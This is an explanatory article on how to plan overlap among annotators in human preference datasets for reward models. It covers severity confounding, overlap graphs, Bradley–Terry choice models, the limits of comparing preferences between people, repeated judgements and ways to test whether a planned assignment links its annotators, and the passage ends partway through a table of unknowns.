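# Designing annotation overlap so that different people's preferences can be compared

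## Why annotators need shared items before their preferences can be compared

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgements of AI-written text. An annotator reads a prompt and one or more responses to it, then picks the best response or gives each one a score. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a response, and then use the reward model to adjust a chatbot. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to fit language models to what people want.

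For a long time, the builders of such datasets wanted one answer per question. They paid a single annotator for each judgement, or paid several and kept the majority's choice, and they attributed disagreement to error. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) trace how researchers came to treat disagreement as useful information, and argue that datasets should preserve it as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). There is good evidence that most disagreement has causes other than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per item, and found diverging preferences in 39% of the examples in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. When they sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, more than 75% had to do with things like length, complexity or a prompt open to more than one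 reading.

Newer datasets therefore often keep every label, with a code for the annotator who gave it. The code matters as much as the label because it links one person's preferences across items. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers to long ones, and half prefer formal answers to chatty ones. Without the codes, nobody can tell whether it is the same half. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that without annotator identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same data.

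Knowing who gave which label is not enough to compare people, because they may have judged different things. An item is what an annotator judges, either a prompt with one fixed response or a prompt with a fixed pair of responses. The assignment is the plan for which annotator judges which items, and overlap means items that more than one annotator judges. Linking means placing judgements from different annotators on a common scale, and it usually depends on overlap.

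### Two annotators, two averages

Ana and Ben rate a chatbot's responses on a scale from 1 to 7. Ana's ratings average 5 and Ben's average 3, but we can't tell from these averages whether Ana likes the chatbot more, because she and Ben rated different responses.

These numbers cannot settle it. Ana may be a lenient rater, or may have received better responses. To see why the two explanations work equally well, write each rating as

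rating = quality of the response − severity of the annotator + noise

where severity is an annotator's constant tendency to rate lower than others (or higher, if the number is negative). Leaving the noise aside, the gap between the averages is a sum of two unknowns:

2 = (average quality of Ana's responses − average quality of Ben's) + (Ben's severity − Ana's severity)

A quality difference of 2 and a severity difference of 0 satisfy the equation, but so do 0 and 2, or 3 and −1. Statisticians say that annotator and item are confounded. Ten thousand more ratings from each person would give a more precise estimate of the gap but would not reveal its cause, because raising the quality of every response Ana rated and her severity by the same amount leaves the model's predicted ratings unchanged.

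Random assignment can partly substitute for shared items. If the responses Ana and Ben rate are drawn at random from one large pool, the average quality of the two sets will even out as the sets grow, and the remaining gap between their average scores will reflect severity. But this compares Ana and Ben only on average, so it can't show whether they would disagree about a particular response. It also doesn't work when people choose their own prompts.

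Now give both of them one response in common, the seventh in this table.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | R5 | R6 | R7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 6 | | | | 6 |
| Ben | | | | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Ana and Ben both rated R7, so the two-point difference between their scores for it suggests that Ben is the harsher rater. Allowing for that, the other responses Ana rated look as good as the other responses Ben rated. If both had given R7 a 5, we would instead conclude that they were equally severe and that Ana had been given better responses.

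One shared item only partly separates the explanations, though. Suppose a person's ratings of the same response vary between occasions with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two people's ratings then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an observed gap of 2 is compatible with a true severity gap from about −1 to 5. Averaging over eight shared items would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.5. Differences in taste can also look like differences in severity. One of the MultiPref prompts asks for a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", and if that were the only item Ana and Ben shared, a fondness for nonsense verse could easily be mistaken for leniency.

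### The overlap graph

The table above is an annotator-by-item table, with a row for each annotator, a column for each item and a judgement in each filled cell. In real datasets, nearly all the cells are empty. Linking depends on which cells are filled, and this is easier to see in a drawing called the overlap graph. The graph has a dot for each annotator and each item, and a line connects an annotator to every item they judged.

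Without R7, the graph for Ana and Ben splits into two pieces, one with Ana and three responses and the other with Ben and three others. Each piece has its own scale, which can shift up or down without contradicting any rating. Because both annotators rated R7, including it joins the pieces and puts them on a shared scale.

Two annotators don't need to share items directly to be compared. If a third annotator, Cleo, shares some items with Ben but none with Ana, the graph still connects Ana to Cleo through Ben. One can estimate how much harsher Cleo is than Ben, and how much harsher Ben is than Ana, and add the two differences. The errors also add up, so a long chain in which each pair shares only a few items can connect everyone and still leave the people at its ends almost impossible to compare.

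### Choices instead of ratings

Many datasets avoid scores and ask the annotator to choose between two responses. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a utility, a number for how much the annotator values it, and makes the chance of a choice depend only on the difference between two utilities:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

Equal utilities give a chance of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

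An advantage of this formula is that it cancels out differences in severity. If Ben values everything two points lower than Ana does, both of his utilities are two points lower and the difference between them doesn't change. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) chose a rating slider for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* partly because it captures how strongly people feel, but they concede that such ratings are less comparable between people than rankings are.

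Because of the same cancellation, comparisons within a prompt determine only the differences in utility between responses to that prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that adding any constant to the utilities of all the responses to one prompt leaves every predicted choice unchanged. A response with a reward of 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 2 on another.

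Differences between annotators are also still confounded with differences between the items they judged. Suppose Ana picks the longer response in 60 of 80 pairs, and Ben picks it in 30 of a different 80. Ana may have more taste for length, or the longer responses in Ana's pairs may have been better. The worry is realistic because length was the most common single cause of disagreement in the sample that Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted, playing a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Having both people judge some of the same pairs helps to tell the two explanations apart.

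### How much overlap existing datasets have

PRISM has essentially no shared items because its participants wrote their own prompts. The 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. Every rating is linked to the participant's code, but each prompt has only one annotator.

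Some near-overlap exists by accident. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of prompts with the same meaning, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked. But the models wrote their answers live, so these participants did not judge the same fixed text. Participants could also be compared through the models they rated, because the average participant rated 14 of the 21. This assumes that a model is about equally good whatever people ask it, an assumption Kirk and colleagues warn against. In their example, if men asked more about aliens and GPT-4 was poor on that topic, men would seem to dislike GPT-4. They reduced the problem by restricting the analysis to participants with equal numbers of each type of conversation, which balances the broad kinds of prompt but not the individual prompts.

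DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, is at the other extreme. For one of its two parts, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had each of 123 people in the United States judge all 350 conversations, expressly to strengthen comparisons between demographic groups. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 remained, with no missing ratings. This design limited coverage, since the 36,400 remaining ratings cover only 350 conversations. In the other part, 173 people in India and the United States each judged a portion of 990 conversations, which gave every conversation 60 to 70 ratings.

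In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, several people annotated each item, but any two annotators generally had few items in common. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref as 10,461 response pairs with four annotations each, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It reports 227 annotators, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues report 189. HelpSteer2 used about 1,000 annotators, with at least three for each response and 3.41 on average. Wang and colleagues remark that their annotators rarely received common sets of samples.

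Each MultiPref item has four annotators, who form six pairs. Across the dataset, that makes about 63,000 cases of two people judging the same item, spread over either 17,766 or 25,651 possible pairs of annotators, so two annotators share two to four items on average. The same calculation for HelpSteer2 gives about a tenth of an item.

HelpSteer2 has another weakness for linking annotators. Wang and colleagues kept only the three labels in closest agreement, and their vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest. In all, filtering discarded about half of the annotations. This makes sense for training a single reward model, but it is very poorly suited to comparing people, because the discarded labels would have shown the differences between annotators most clearly.

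Community Alignment is the newest and largest of these datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Each comparison is a choice among four responses, three of which a model generated under instructions to make them differ. Annotators wrote most of the prompts, but the researchers fixed the first prompt and its responses in advance for some conversations. Of these fixed sets, 2,582 have at least ten annotators each. Annotators wrote all later prompts, so the planned overlap is limited to first turns.

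The size of the shared part is unclear. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that users received a ready-made opening prompt about 2% of the time, but 2,582 sets with ten annotators each already make 25,820 comparisons, or 11% of the total. The 2% may refer to distinct prompts.

| Dataset | Annotators | Annotators per item | Items that two annotators share, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
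| PRISM | 1,500 | 1 | 0 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | at least 10 for 2,582 items | at least 0.02 |
| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | 3 to 5 | about 0.1 |
| MultiPref | 189 or 227 | 4 | 2.4 to 3.5 |
| DICES (990 conversations) | 173 | 60 to 70 | about 120 to 160 |
| DICES (350 conversations) | 123 | 123 | 350 |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The Community Alignment figure is a lower bound, because many items may have well over ten annotators. Overlap also varies widely around all the averages, since two people who annotated many items will have far more items in common than two who stopped early.

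Zhang, Milli and colleagues call Community Alignment "the first preference dataset to include prompt-level overlap in annotators". A footnote excludes DICES because it covers safety rather than general preferences, which is fair. But the claim is wrong as worded, because MultiPref and HelpSteer2, both from 2024, cover general requests and have several annotators on every item. The Community Alignment paper's survey of earlier datasets mentions neither. Both were first published with only aggregated labels, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues had already released the individual ones. Community Alignment does have more annotators per item, with ten or more compared with three to five in the other two. The paper's conclusion also contains a narrower claim, that the dataset is the first to combine overlap with written explanations of people's choices, which may well be true.

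Overlap can also serve other purposes, such as estimating how reliable each annotator is. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for this on MultiPref. The method assumes that every pair of responses has one correct preference, so it would rate an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes as unreliable. Comparing people's preferences requires a model in which annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong.

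### A running example

Suppose a research team has recruited 57 annotators whom it expects to disagree, and can pay each of them for 80 judgements, or 4,560 in total. Each judgement can be a rating or a choice about one item.

The team could give everyone the same 80 items, as the smaller part of DICES does. All 1,596 pairs of annotators would then share every item, but the dataset would cover only 80. If the team instead never repeated an item, as in PRISM, the dataset would cover 4,560 items, but no two annotators would have any in common.

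Between these extremes the team has three main ways of assigning the work:

- Anchors: everyone judges a small common set of items, and spends the rest of the 80 judgements on items that nobody else sees.
- Balanced blocks: nobody judges everything, but the team arranges the assignment so that every two items are judged together by the same number of annotators.
- Random draws: each annotator receives 80 items drawn by chance from a common pool.

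## Deciding what the common scale must show and whether the labels can show it

Before choosing between anchors, balanced blocks and random draws, the team has to decide what it wants to compare. It may want to correct for severity, so that a harsh rater's 4 counts the same as a lenient rater's 6. It may want to know whether Ana cares more than Ben about a particular difference. Or it may want to place each person's tastes on separate scales for length, formality and so on. Each aim needs its own model, and each model leaves part of the scale for the researchers to fix by convention. With some kinds of label, certain comparisons are impossible however much overlap there is.

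### Correcting for severity

As with Ana and Ben, the model treats a rating as the quality q(i) of item i minus the severity s(a) of annotator a, plus noise. Adding the same amount to every quality and every severity leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the origin of the scale is arbitrary. A common choice is to set the average severity to zero. Quality and severity are both measured in points on the rating scale.

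This model assumes that each item has a single quality, the same for everyone. Shared items must therefore hold the same relative positions for all annotators, whose ratings may differ only by a constant and by noise. This invariance assumption is why a two-point gap on R7 can stand for a two-point gap on everything else, and people with different tastes violate it. Suppose R7 is a formal response, and Ana and Ben also share R8, a chatty one.

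| | R7 (formal) | R8 (chatty) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 |

Judging by R7, Ben is two points harsher than Ana. Judging by R8, he is two points more lenient, and the average of the two makes them equally severe. More data would not settle the matter. If each person has a taste t(a, i) for each item, the model becomes

rating = q(i) + t(a, i) − s(a) + noise

and raising all of Ben's tastes and his severity by one point leaves his predicted ratings unchanged. His severity has no definite value until the researchers name a set of items over which tastes are supposed to average out. If that set holds four responses like R7 and four like R8, Ana and Ben are equally severe. If it holds seven like R7 and one like R8, Ben comes out 1.5 points harsher.

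Differences in how people read the instructions cause the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They point out that consistency checks cannot reveal this, since a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give very consistent ratings. Clearer instructions would reduce differences in reading but not in values, so the next step depends on the cause. Both kinds of difference distort a severity correction, and tests for differential item functioning can find the items responsible only if enough of the other items are unaffected.

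The one-dimensional model is even more restrictive for choices. If everyone shares the same utilities and differs only in how reliably they act on them, everyone prefers the same response in every pair, and all disagreement is noise. A team that expects real disagreement should not use this model to measure it.

### Comparing strength of preference

To let people disagree, give each annotator their own utilities. The Bradley–Terry model for annotator a is then

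P(a chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(a) × (u(a, A) − u(a, B))))

β(a) is the inverse temperature, which measures how closely a person's choices follow their utilities. At zero, the person is equally likely to pick either response, and at very high values they almost always pick the one they prefer.

The probability depends only on the product of β and the utility difference, so each person's unit is arbitrary, as well as their origin. Suppose Ana chooses A over B 88% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time. The products are 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ana may care twice as much as Ben, or she may care equally and choose more consistently. If they both judge a hundred more pairs and Ana's product is twice Ben's on every one, we will be very sure of the factor of two but no closer to knowing its cause.

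Ratings have the same limitation. If Ana gives three shared responses 2, 4 and 6, and Ben gives them 3, 4 and 5, we can convert Ben's scores into Ana's by doubling them and subtracting 4. We then know which scores correspond on the two scales, but not whether Ana feels more strongly about the responses or simply uses more of the scale. Overlap can align two scales in this way, but treating one person's unit of preference as equal to another's requires an assumption. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility.

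Researchers often make that assumption without much discussion. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) put every utility between 0 and 1 and give everyone the same β. This is a weaker assumption than stretching each person's utilities to fill the whole range, which would exaggerate the preferences of someone who finds all the responses about equally good. But it still treats a difference of 0.3 as the same amount of preference in everyone.

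The noise level can change conclusions even when nobody's utilities change. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe two equally common types of user who judge three responses:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. A single reward fitted to everyone's choices ranks response 1 above response 2 if β is 1 and all pairs are equally common, but the order reverses if β is 0.5, so that people choose more noisily. Some newer training methods therefore let sensitivity vary between people or between comparisons. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) discusses such scales but does not treat the fitted scale as a measure of annotators' noise, because disagreement can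 also come from vague tasks or legitimate differences in preference.

A cautious team can limit itself to statements that stay true if the unit of anyone's utility scale changes. It can report that Ana prefers A and Ben prefers B, that Ana's preference for A over B is stronger than her preference for C over D, or that Ana chooses A 88% of the time. Adding Ana's utilities to Ben's, or calling one of them more passionate, assumes that their units are equal, and the team should state that assumption.

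### Mapping people on several dimensions of taste

A map of tastes needs a model in which people can weigh the same qualities differently. The simplest is linear. With two dimensions,

u(a, i) = w₁(a) × x₁(i) + w₂(a) × x₂(i)

where x₁ and x₂ might be the length and formality of a response, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights annotator a gives them. The number of dimensions is the rank of the model. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use a model of this kind, and it allows exactly what invariance forbids. Someone with a positive weight on formality and someone with a negative one will order R7 and R8 in opposite ways, without either of them being in error.

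The axes have a fixed meaning if the researchers measure length and formality themselves, but they are arbitrary if an algorithm finds the dimensions that best explain the judgements. For example, the researchers could replace length and formality with their sum and their difference, and replace each person's weights with half the sum and half the difference of the old ones. Every predicted utility would stay the same, but Ana's weights of 2 for length and 0 for formality would become 1 and 1, so she would appear to care equally about two things instead of only about length. Only statements that don't depend on the axes are safe, such as how Ana and Ben would each choose between two given responses.

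Stanford's *Choice Model P2* lecture slides describe an alternative, the ideal-point model, which places people and responses in one space and assumes that each person prefers the closest response. This model can sometimes learn preferences from less data, but researchers must choose how to measure distance. With an ordinary distance, the whole space can be shifted, rotated or flipped without changing the predicted preferences.

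More dimensions require more judgements from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, when the features are known, a person's weights can be determined from their choice probabilities if the pairs they judge differ in enough independent ways. If every pair Ana sees differs in length but not in formality, we can't learn from her choices how much she values formality. The minimum number of suitably varied pairs is the number of weights, but one choice per pair gives only a rough idea of the probability.

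The 80 judgements per person in the running example may be enough for a few dimensions, but a reward model represents a response with far more. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA. Ana's 80 judgements alone are far too few to estimate her weights on all of them. The team has to assume that people differ along a small number of dimensions and combine everyone's judgements to find those dimensions. This takes more overlap than linking two people's severity, which could be done with a single shared item.

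### One comparison per person

Many systems collect very little from each person, and hope that a large crowd will make up for it. Gölz and colleagues show that for some questions it can't. Suppose the aim is to find which of two responses has the higher average utility, and grant the assumption that everyone's units are equal. Let β be 5. In a population of users, 60% favour A by 0.3 and 40% favour B by 0.6. B is better on average, because

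0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.06

Now ask each person to choose once. Those who favour A by 0.3 choose it 81.8% of the time, and those who favour B by 0.6 choose A 4.7% of the time. The share of votes for A is

0.6 × 0.818 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.51

so A wins a narrow majority. The reason is that the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. Doubling the strength of a preference from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the chance of choosing the favourite only from 82% to 95%, and strong preferences therefore count for less than they should.

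The same 51% would result if everybody favoured A by 0.008, in which case A would be better. With one anonymous vote per person, the two populations produce identical data, even if millions vote, so no method of counting the votes can distinguish them.

The loss can be large when there are many options. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a minority cares greatly about one option and the majority cares slightly about all the others. For instance, 20% of people might have a utility of 1 for option A and 0 for everything else, while 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for everything else. At β = 5, the vote on every pair of options splits almost exactly in half, so the votes barely distinguish A from the other options, even though A's average utility is 0.20 and each of the others' is 0.08. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method based on one comparison per person can guarantee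 much more than 40% of the best achievable average utility at this β.

The map of tastes has a similar problem. Chidambaram and colleagues consider a population in which half the people have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Any pair of responses splits the vote evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. They show that asking each person to choose among three responses can remove the ambiguity. Suppose half the people assign utilities of 2, 0 and −2 to a long, a medium and a short response, and the other half assign −2, 0 and 2. Under the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, the long and short responses each get 44% of the votes and the medium one gets 12%. If everyone were indifferent, each would get a third.

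The general proof, which comes from econometrics, requires responses that vary along every dimension and an assignment that doesn't depend on people's tastes. It recovers the distribution of tastes in the population, but doesn't place any particular person within that distribution. The practical gain is also modest so far. In a simulation by Chidambaram and colleagues, each user chose once among two or three phrases, and two of the three types of user had exactly opposite tastes. Going from two options to three raised the accuracy of the resulting models for the opposed types from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% each, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types known reached 71% to 77%. Community Alignment already offers more than two options, with four responses in every comparison.

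Keeping track of who gave each label helps too. Shirali and colleagues prove that the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous choices, then show that pairing each label with one other label from the same user allows a partial correction. They also find that even when every type of user judges every pair, methods that train the chatbot directly on the choices are guaranteed to reach the right answer only if they discard every pair on which the types disagree. Fitting a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding those pairs but requires more resources.

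### How many repeats are enough

The direct remedy for the 51% problem is to ask each person about the same pair more than once. With enough repeats, one could estimate each person's chance of choosing A, convert it into a utility difference, and average the differences. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, October 2026) works out how many repeats this takes.

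The goal is to rank AI models by average utility across users and tasks. Each user, drawn at random, gets a task, sees the outputs of two models, and makes d choices about that same pair. Utilities lie between 0 and 1 and may differ between people in any way. Everyone has the same known β, and repeated choices are independent. Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. Having few votes per user is a real difficulty in existing data. An early release from Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

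A natural approach is to find the utility difference that best fits each person's d choices, limit it to the possible range from −1 to 1, and average over people. If someone's true difference is 1, chance can push the estimate below 1 but never above it, so the estimate is too low on average, by an amount proportional to 1/√d. Adding people doesn't remove this bias, because the estimates for all such people are biased in the same direction. To get the bias below Δ, d must be on the order of 1/Δ², which is about 4,400 repeats for a gap of 0.015, ignoring constant factors.

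Aiyer and Shao then show that far fewer will do. If p is a person's chance of choosing A, their utility difference can be written as an endless sum:

u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × [(p − (1−p)) + (p² − (1−p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1−p)³)/3 + …]

The chance that the person chooses A three times running is p³, so three repeats are enough to estimate the first three terms without bias, and d repeats are enough for the first d. One formula that does so replaces the best-fitting estimate for a person who chose A in W of the d comparisons with

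(H(W) − H(d − W)) / β

where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. Only the missing terms cause bias, and they shrink exponentially as d grows. The number of repeats therefore needs to grow only like log(1/Δ), which for a gap of 0.015 is about 4, again before constant factors.

Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can work with fewer repeats. With d repeats per person, one can learn the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, but nothing more about how p varies. They construct two populations that have the same values for all of these averages but rank the two models in opposite orders. When d = 1, only the average of p, the 51%, is known, which is the problem Gölz and colleagues found. Each further repeat reduces the largest gap that can stay hidden in this way by only a roughly constant factor, so the logarithmic number of repeats is unavoidable.

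The table below shows the formula's results for the population in which 60% favour A by 0.3 and 40% favour B by 0.6. The last column is the number of people needed for the estimate to be twice its standard error.

| Repeats per person | Estimated average advantage of A | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.004 | wrong sign |
| 5 | −0.003 | about 75,000 |
| 10 | −0.021 | about 1,500 |
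| Unlimited | −0.060 | about 220 |

The sign becomes correct at five repeats, but the margin is so small that it would take a huge crowd to detect it. The improvement over the natural approach is a worst-case guarantee, not a gain in every case. Here, the natural approach with five repeats gives −0.043, which is closer to the truth. The constants behind the logarithm also depend on β. At β = 5, a person with the largest possible difference chooses A 99.3% of the time, and the missing terms for that person eventually shrink by less than 1% with each repeat.

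A random number of repeats saves more labour than a fixed one. Aiyer and Shao describe a method that questions most people once or twice and a few people many times, and gives the rare long sequences more weight. In their simulations, the method averaged between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person and pair, even as the gap fell from 0.06 to 0.002, though the maximum number of comparisons still had to grow.

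None of this would let the team in the running example rank A and B for the whole population. Even if the team knew the exact utilities of its 57 annotators, the standard error of their average would be 0.058, about the size of the gap. The team's data are better suited to comparing the 57 annotators with each other, and repeats have a different use in that comparison.

### Lasting disagreement, noise and hidden ties

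When annotators split evenly on an item, they may form two camps with firm and opposite views. They may also be wavering, so that the same people would split differently tomorrow, or they may have no preference and have chosen only because the form required it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

A choice of the first response counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. Each annotator has a lean, m, between −1 and +1, which is the average answer they would give if asked many times. The average of m across annotators, μ, is the overall preference, and the variance of m, τ, is the persistent disagreement. The share of answers that would be a tie, a refusal or an abstention if the form allowed it is α. Forced choices from anonymous people determine only μ. For an even split, where μ = 0, τ and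 α can each be anything from 0 to 1, as long as they add up to no more than 1.

An option to abstain reveals α directly. Repeats by the same annotator reveal τ. A person with lean m chooses the first response with probability (1 + m)/2, so two independent answers from that person differ with probability (1 − m²)/2. Answers from two different people differ with probability (1 − μ²)/2. Subtracting the average of the former probability over annotators from the latter gives

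disagreement between annotators − disagreement within annotators = τ/2

Say that two annotators disagree about an item 42% of the time, and that one annotator asked twice disagrees with themselves 12% of the time. Then

τ = 2 × (0.42 − 0.12) = 0.60

The calculation needs both overlap, which gives the 42% disagreement between annotators, and repeats, which give the 12% disagreement within annotators. The 42% corresponds to a 70–30 split, for which the total variance of the answers is 0.84. Of this, 0.60 comes from persistent differences between people and 0.24 from individuals wavering. One population that fits has 73% of people choosing the first response 94% of the time, and 27% choosing it 6% of the time. If disagreement within annotators had also been 42%, τ would have been zero, and there would be no persistent difference between people on this item to map.

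A good estimate for a single item takes many repeated judgments. If all 57 annotators judged one item twice, the figure of 12% would have a standard error of about 4 points, which alone adds an uncertainty of 0.09 to τ. Estimating an average over items takes far fewer repeats than estimating each item separately. If each annotator repeated 8 of their items, using a tenth of the budget, the 456 repeats would give the average disagreement within annotators a standard error of about 1.5 points, which contributes an uncertainty of only 0.03 to the average τ.

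Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the theory. They note that τ counts stable differences in how people understand the task as persistent disagreement, just as it counts differences in values. Their model also assumes that people without a preference choose at random each time, with equal odds. If Ben always picks the response on the left when he can't decide, his repeated answers will agree, and his habit will look like a preference. Swapping the order of the responses for the repeat guards against this.

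### Whether repeated answers are independent

Both the identity for τ and the results of Aiyer and Shao assume that a person's second answer is unaffected by the first. But people remember what they said, and may want to appear consistent. This makes the measured disagreement within annotators too low and the estimated persistent disagreement too high. Suppose the true disagreement within annotators is 24%, but on half of the repeats people give their earlier answer again from memory. The researchers would observe 12% and calculate a τ of 0.60, when the correct value is 2 × (0.42 − 0.24) = 0.36.

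Annotators clearly do not remember their earlier ratings perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for accidental repeats, in which a participant had sent the same prompt to the same model and received the same response. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. The average difference in these cases was 35 points, and the largest was 90. One participant rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Because the researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, the cases do not show how often repeated answers differ and cannot be used to estimate disagreement within annotators. A slider rating is also harder to remember than a choice between two responses.

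Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, often about trivial matters such as greetings. In another 14, they thought people had built a preference on the spot from whatever came to mind. One participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. Someone who judges this way has no fixed leaning that repeated ratings could reveal, and the result will depend on how much their circumstances change between the two occasions.

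Rewording a repeated item makes it harder to recognise, but wording also affects judgements. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings. About 71% of the paired ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. Reworded repeats will therefore tend to overstate a person's inconsistency, while exact repeats tend to understate it. A team that can collect some of each, spaced well apart among other items, could use the two estimates as a rough range for the persistent disagreement.

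## Testing whether a planned assignment can be linked

Whether a plan links its annotators depends almost entirely on who judges which items, rather than on their answers, so the team can test the plan before paying for any labels. Some programs for analysing ratings also warn about unlinked groups, but only after the ratings are collected.

The right test depends on the model. If the model corrects only for severity, the team just has to check that the overlap graph is connected. A model that maps taste in several dimensions needs more overlap, and testing for it requires some counting and a short computation. Both tests assume ratings without noise. A plan that passes may still give very imprecise comparisons, so the team should also estimate the likely errors.

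### Counting the pieces of the overlap graph

To find the connected components, you pick any annotator and mark every item on that person's list. You then mark everyone else who judges one of those items, along with all the items on their lists, and repeat until there is nothing new to mark. The marked annotators and items form one connected component. If any annotator is still unmarked, you start again from that person. The number of starts is the number of components.

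Each component has its own free constant, because its scale can shift independently of the others. Without R7, Ana and Ben's graph has two components, so it has two free constants. One is the arbitrary origin that every severity model has. The other is the gap in severity between Ana and Ben, which the team wants to know. In general, a plan with c components leaves c − 1 such gaps undetermined. If nobody in the running example shares an item, there are 57 components and 56 unknown gaps.

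*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2015) proves this result for panels that grade things like grant proposals. It also simulates how much correcting for assessors' severity helps when the graph is connected. In the simulation, 15 assessors gave 3,000 items scores out of 100, and the assessors differed in severity as much as the items differed in value. With two assessors per item, plain averages were wrong by about 10 points. Reducing the error to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but only two or three with the correction.

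Joining m annotators and n items into one component takes at least m + n − 1 judgements. A connected graph with exactly that many is a tree, with only one route between any two points. Suppose the team gives each of its 57 annotators one common item and 79 private ones. That makes 4,504 items and 4,560 judgements, exactly the minimum. The plan links everyone, but if Ana skips the common item, the team can't compare her preferences with anyone else's.

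A plan with very few ratings can still work if something other than the item provides the link. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs*, a help page for rating-analysis software, describes 32 students who each wrote three essays, and 12 judges. Having every judge read every essay takes 1,152 ratings. A minimal plan takes 96, one per essay, and links the judges by sending each student's three essays to three different judges. The minimal plan has low precision and assumes that a student's ability carries over from one essay to the next. With chatbots, annotators can similarly be linked through the models they rated, but this has the weakness already seen in PRISM.

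### Counting the unknowns in a map of tastes

In a linear model of rank r, every annotator has r weights and every item has r features, so m annotators and n items have r(m + n) numbers between them. Some of these are a matter of convention, because the axes are arbitrary. Researchers can replace the features with any r independent mixtures of them and adjust the weights to match. The recipe for the mixtures is an r-by-r table of numbers, so r² of the numbers are conventional, which leaves

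unknowns = r(m + n) − r² = r(m + n − r)

For r = 1 this is m + n − 1, the same as the minimum for severity. Every entry in a rank-1 table is a weight times a feature, and taking logarithms gives a sum, much like quality minus severity, so the graph condition is the same too. *Results on the algebraic matroid of the determinantal variety* (Tsakiris, 2020) explains that the smallest workable patterns at rank 1 are exactly the trees.

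A plan needs at least as many judgements as unknowns. The next table gives the number of unknowns when the team spreads its 4,560 judgements evenly over the items.

| Judges per item | Items | Unknowns at rank 1 | Unknowns at rank 2 | Unknowns at rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,560 | 4,616 | 9,230 | 13,842 |
| 2 | 2,280 | 2,336 | 4,670 | 7,002 |
| 3 | 1,520 | 1,576 | 3,150 | 4,722 |
| 4 | 1,140 | 1,196 | 2,390 | 3,582 |

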